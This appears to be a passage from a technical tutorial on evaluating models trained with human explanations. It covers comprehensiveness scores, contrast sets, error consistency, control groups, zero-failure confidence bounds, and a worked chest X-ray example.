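Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence falls when the evidence is deleted. If a model is 90% confident that a review is positive, and 35% confident once someone deletes "wonderful", the comprehensiveness is 0.55. DeYoung and colleagues delete the words that the model's own explanation picks out, which tests whether that explanation is faithful. A developer who wants to know whether the model relies on the human evidence should instead delete what the person marked, and separately delete the suspected shortcut, since the model may use both. Foreground preference is a similar test that compares accuracy on the object alone with accuracy on the shortcut alone.

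Deleting the key words from a review or covering the lungs in an X-ray with a black rectangle produces an input unlike ordinary training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) says it is unclear whether tests that delete words measure how informative those words were or only how well the model handles unnatural text. *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) raises the same problem for images.

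*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that a model's comprehensiveness score can rise sharply while its predictions on complete inputs stay the same. It describes a wrapper program that detects whether a film review is complete, contains only the highlighted words or lacks them. The wrapper passes complete reviews to the original model, so those predictions don't change. When the highlighted words are missing, it sets the probability of the original label to zero. On one dataset, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best attribution method scored 0.38 without it.

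This wrapper has to be built deliberately, but some explanation-based training has a similar effect. The uncertainty objective that Dembinsky and colleagues tested penalises confident predictions when the marked object is missing. A model trained this way should score well on comprehensiveness whether or not it uses the object in complete images.

The simplest partial remedy is to remove a random part of the same size and compare the results. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) recommends this after finding that the usual scores can mislead on text from new sources. Another is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) does this by adding a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. This makes the test fairer,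 but the developer then has to deploy the model trained on those copies, because the results may not hold for one trained without them.

The remaining option is to replace evidence with something natural instead of removing it. For the X-ray, the developer would paste in a real tag from another hospital. The developer should also paste in a second copy of the original tag design. If that changes diagnoses too, the model is reacting to the editing.

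### Unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests

Swapping tags tests for only one shortcut. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, put together a broader set of tests for text classifiers trained with an explanation loss:

- *Unseen datasets* contain the same task from a different source. Models that had trained on short film reviews (SST) had to classify product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp and much longer film reviews.
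- *Contrast sets* contain real test items that people have edited slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. "The plot was gripping" might become "The plot was dull". A model that relies on some other feature of the sentence will keep its old answer.
- *Functional tests* contain simple sentences generated from templates, each of which tests one ability. They cover vocabulary, typos and irrelevant additions, negation and other logic, and names that shouldn't affect the answer.

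Joshi and colleagues compared several explanation losses with training on labels alone. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for two of the losses, both applied to input-times-gradient. The *distance* loss penalises the gap between each word's attribution and its highlight. The *ranking* loss only requires highlighted words to score higher than the others. The last column shows how many points accuracy fell when the original film reviews were replaced with those in a contrast set.

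| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Lost on contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 3.3 |
| Distance loss | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Ranking loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 2.6 |

The three training methods were indistinguishable on familiar reviews. On every unseen dataset, the distance loss did best and the ranking loss did worst. But the ranking loss produced the fewest failures on tests with typos and irrelevant additions, and on vocabulary tests it produced far fewer failures than training on labels alone. A developer who ran only one kind of test could therefore have judged the ranking loss to be either the best or the worst of the three.

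The best loss also depended on the task. When models had to judge how two sentences relate, the ranking loss raised the F1 score on an unseen dataset from 46.2 to 55.3, more than any other loss did. In an earlier version of the study, Joshi and colleagues also trained models to find names in news stories. On text from other sources, the best loss raised F1 only from 20.8 to 21.7.

These results are among the most encouraging for explanation losses, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The labels-only model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three runs, so its average could easily be off by 4 points. Ferreira and colleagues ran each method 15 times and found a much smaller gain from their penalty on attention.

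The study also had no group trained on random highlights. On unseen datasets, highlights generated from standard lists of sentiment words worked slightly better than highlights people had made for each sentence, which suggests that the annotators' particular reasons weren't essential there. The human highlights did better on the contrast sets and functional tests, where a word list is less useful.

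The share of pairs in which a model answers both items correctly is a better measure than the change in average accuracy, which can hide what happens to individual pairs. For example, a model that scores 90% on both the original and the edited items may answer both correctly in anywhere from 80% to 90% of pairs.

Contrast sets also suit language models that have learned the reasons behind their rules. Suppose a rule forbids an assistant from giving out customers' addresses because someone might use them to harm a customer. The developer can then write four kinds of request.

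| | The rule's wording applies | The wording doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| The reason applies | A stranger asks for a customer's address | A stranger asks when a customer usually leaves home |
| The reason doesn't apply | A verified customer asks which address is on their own account | A customer asks about opening hours |

A model that learned only the rule's wording will refuse both requests in the left column, while one that learned the reason will refuse both in the top row. The requests about a stranger's address and opening hours don't help distinguish the models, because both models will respond to them in the same way. The developer should also give the requests to people, because people may sometimes follow a rule strictly even where its reason doesn't seem to apply.

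### People and models on the same altered images

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) compared radiologists with neural networks on breast X-rays. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 examinations for signs of cancer. The researchers had blurred the images at nine levels, from none to severe. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a randomly chosen level, because a first reading could influence a second. Five neural networks classified every examination at every level.

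Blurring made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks worse but had almost no effect on the radiologists. When the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion, the difference between people and networks disappeared. A developer should therefore choose medically meaningful subgroups in advance and report the results for each one separately. The subgroups in this study were small, as only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had a malignant lesion.

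Seven radiologists also marked the most suspicious regions in 120 examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marks harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring inside the marks did much less harm. The networks were evidently sensitive to fine detail outside the regions the radiologists found most suspicious.

Makino and colleagues then trained networks on blurred images to see whether unfamiliarity explained the effect. For soft tissue lesions, it mostly did. The retrained networks separated cancer from other cases about as well on blurred images as the original networks did on sharp ones, so the fine detail was not essential for the task. But the original networks still responded to its loss when the radiologists didn't, so the claim that these networks respond as radiologists do is false whether or not unfamiliarity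 was the cause.

A developer could use the study's design to test explanation-based training, which the study itself didn't do. The explanation-trained model, a labels-only model and a group of radiologists would all judge the same altered images. The main result would be how often each model disagrees with the radiologists, compared with how often the radiologists disagree with each other.

### Error consistency

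A model can be as accurate as people while making mistakes on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to measure this. For each image, the researcher records only whether each of two observers was right. Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is

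$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, which gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 1 means the observers were always right and wrong on the same images, and 0 means they were right or wrong together no more often than expected by chance. The examples below compare three invented models with a radiologist who is right on 80 of 100 X-rays.

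| Model | Both right | Only radiologist right | Only model right | Both wrong | Model's accuracy | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 95% | 0.35 |

For model A, observed agreement is 0.84 and expected agreement is $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$, so $\kappa = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5$. Model B is as accurate as A, but its mistakes overlap with the radiologist's only as often as expected by chance. Model C makes mistakes only on cases the radiologist also gets wrong, yet its kappa is lower than A's because 0.35 is the highest value possible at its level of accuracy.

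*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) examines this limitation. If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies some of the other's responses and answers the rest independently, kappa equals the share it would have to copy to produce the observed overlap. When their accuracies differ, the maximum possible kappa is lower. Kappa is always zero if exactly one observer is perfectly accurate, and undefined if both are. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency reported between people and models to differences in accuracy.

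Klein and colleagues recommend images on which accuracy is about 75%, and no more than 90%. They also suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer, because the 95% confidence interval can still be 0.2 wide with 400. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 models with people, the gap between people and models remained, but many differences between individual models were within the margin of error.

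Models have become more human-like by this measure, though unevenly. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers' consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports consistency between 0.15 and 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the answers of 45 models with the recorded answers of ten people on 80 black silhouettes of objects. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, and only four of the 34 models that were more accurate than people reached that level.

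The test used just 80 silhouettes, so a larger sample could easily change that count. The study also found that models ranked very differently across its four tasks, so a good result on silhouettes is weak evidence that a model groups colours as people do.

High consistency doesn't prove that a model and a person use the same method. Two observers could both fail on blurry images for different reasons. Kappa is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so the observers also count as agreeing if one mistakes a dog for a cat and the other mistakes it for a truck.

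Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every case falls into one category. *SpecEval* (2025) used it to compare raters who judged whether language models' responses followed a written specification, and the values looked low mainly because most responses did. Suppose two raters each mark 95% of responses as compliant and agree on 92% of them. Chance would produce agreement on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. A developer should also report the raw agreement and include enough difficult cases for violations to occur.

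### Control groups that isolate the explanations

A model trained on human explanations may do well for reasons other than the explanations. To check this, the developer trains control groups that differ from the main group in as few ways as possible.

| Control group | What remains the same | What a difference from the main group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Inputs and labels | The explanation procedure as a whole has an effect |
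| Irrelevant rationales | Loss, and amount of marking | The content of the marks matters |
| Shuffled rationales | The rationales, each attached to another example | A rationale has to fit its own example |
| Equal amounts of text | Rules, and length and quality of the writing | Reasons help more than other text |
| Correct actions without reasons | Situations and actions | Stating reasons adds something to the demonstrations |

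A model trained only on labels is the most common control and the weakest, because it can't distinguish the effect of a radiologist's judgement from the general benefit of an additional penalty. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured that benefit with random highlights.

Lungs are in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a shuffled box, taken from another patient, still covers most of the lungs and excludes the tag. If shuffled boxes work as well as the correct ones, the model may have learned to ignore the edges of the image, which is useful but doesn't require a radiologist to mark each patient. The random boxes in the irrelevant group should be free to fall anywhere, including on the tag, or they will also train the model to ignore it.

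For language models, the text given to the groups without reasons must be written as carefully as the text that includes them. Li and colleagues compared specifications of equal length. A developer can control the comparison more tightly by keeping the action and advice word for word and changing only the passage that explains them.

Tests should also hold annotators' time equal, since a developer who skips rationales can collect more labels. Joshi and colleagues timed 178 online workers, who took about 141 seconds to label a review and 110 seconds to highlight the reasons for a label they were given. On unseen datasets, about 30 minutes of highlighting existing training reviews improved accuracy as much as 24 hours of labelling new ones. The advantage levelled off after the first few hours. This is good evidence that highlights can be worth collecting, though it doesn't show why they work.

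### Repeated runs, separate data and retesting

Testing a claim about a training method requires several runs with different random seeds in every group. In one of Joshi and colleagues' settings, accuracy on Yelp averaged 77.7% with a standard deviation of 26.5 points over three runs, so at least one run must have scored far below the average. For a claim about one particular model, the developer has to test the model that people will use rather than rely on an average over other runs.

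The data used to choose settings must be separate from the data used for the final test. Joshi and colleagues chose their settings on familiar reviews and kept the unseen datasets for testing. A developer who wants to choose $\lambda$ using images from an outside hospital needs images from another outside hospital for the final test. A test set also becomes tuning data once someone has used it to fix a fault.

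The results apply only to the version tested. As the dispatcher experiment showed, a few contradictory examples can undo earlier training, so even a small amount of further training is a reason to test again. The developer should use new cases if the old ones may have entered the training data.

### What zero failures means

Suppose a developer swaps the tags on 300 randomly chosen X-rays and no diagnosis changes. The failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

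$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model passes all $n = 300$ trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. A model that failed on 1% of patients would still pass all 300 trials nearly 5% of the time. The bound is roughly $3/n$, so 30 trials without a failure give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% allows up to 100 failures among 10,000 patients. It also assumes the trials are independent, so ten images from each of 30 patients, or 300 rewordings of ten prompts, don't count as 300 trials.

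The bound holds only for the population sampled, and it is much weaker for small subgroups. If nine of the 300 images came from portable scanners and the model failed on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for such scanners is 28%. Random sampling also can't bound the failure rate when someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause failures, so that case requires a certificate.

### A worked evaluation of the X-ray classifier

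The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a classifier on X-rays from two hospitals, with a penalty on gradients outside the lungs. The claim is that, for adults X-rayed at Hospital C, the diagnosis doesn't depend on which hospital's tag is on the image. The comparison group is Hospital C's radiologists, and the permitted failure rate is 1%. The developer also requires at least 80% of the attribution to fall inside the radiologists' boxes.

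The developer trains five models on labels only, five on random boxes and five on the radiologists' boxes, and chooses every setting without using images from Hospital C. The test set has one image from each of 600 randomly chosen patients at Hospital C. The developer makes two versions of each image, one with the tag of the training hospital that had many pneumonia patients and one with the other training hospital's tag. The table gives averages over five runs.

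| Measure | Labels only | Random boxes | Radiologists' boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution inside the lungs, guided method | 38% | 37% | 91% |
| Attribution inside the lungs, held-out method | 41% | 42% | 48% |
| AUC at Hospital C | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Diagnoses that differ between the two tags | 25% | 20% | 18% |

The explanation score passes easily. The first reason to doubt the claim is that the held-out method rises by only 7 points, compared with 53 for the guided method.

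The developer then examines the model chosen for deployment, one of the five trained on the radiologists' boxes. It diagnoses pneumonia in 72 of the 600 patients when their images carry one tag and in 174 when they carry the other. The tag alone changes 102 diagnoses, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 20%. Pasting in a second copy of the same tag changes only two, so the editing itself isn't the cause.

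Each image also goes to one radiologist, with a randomly chosen tag. The radiologists diagnose pneumonia in 61 of 300 patients with the first tag and 63 of 300 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's response to the tag is therefore unlike theirs and far above the permitted 1%, so the claim is false.

The developer might still want to report that the training helped. Compared with labels only, the radiologists' boxes reduced the effect of the tag by 7 points, but random boxes reduced it by 5. If results within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs aren't enough to show that the 2-point difference between the two kinds of boxes is real.

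### What the results allow a developer to claim

No set of test results justifies saying without qualification that a model thinks like a radiologist, because each test covers only particular images and changes. More limited claims can still be accurate and useful.

| Results | Wording they justify |
|---|---|
| Only the guided attribution method matches the human marks | "On images like those in training, this method highlights the regions that radiologists marked." |
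| Held-out methods match too | "Several attribution methods highlight the regions that radiologists marked. We haven't shown that the diagnosis depends on them." |
| Performance improves at a new hospital, but random marks help as much | "This training procedure improved performance at Hospital C. We can't attribute the improvement to the radiologists' reasons." |
| Human marks help more than random ones across repeated runs | "Training on radiologists' marks improved performance at Hospital C." |
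| A language model behaves better with reasons than with equally long and careful text without them | "In these scenarios, adding reasons improved behaviour more than adding other text." |
| None of 300 independent tag swaps changes a diagnosis | "We are 95% confident that swapping these tags changes no more than about 1% of diagnoses at Hospital C." |
| Error consistency matches the level between radiologists | "The model tends to be wrong on the same images as radiologists." |
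| The model agrees with radiologists on altered images as often as they agree with each other | "For these alterations at Hospital C, the model responds much as radiologists do." |
| The explanation score passes and the tag swap fails | "The model's highlights match radiologists' marks, but its diagnosis still depends on the hospital tag." |
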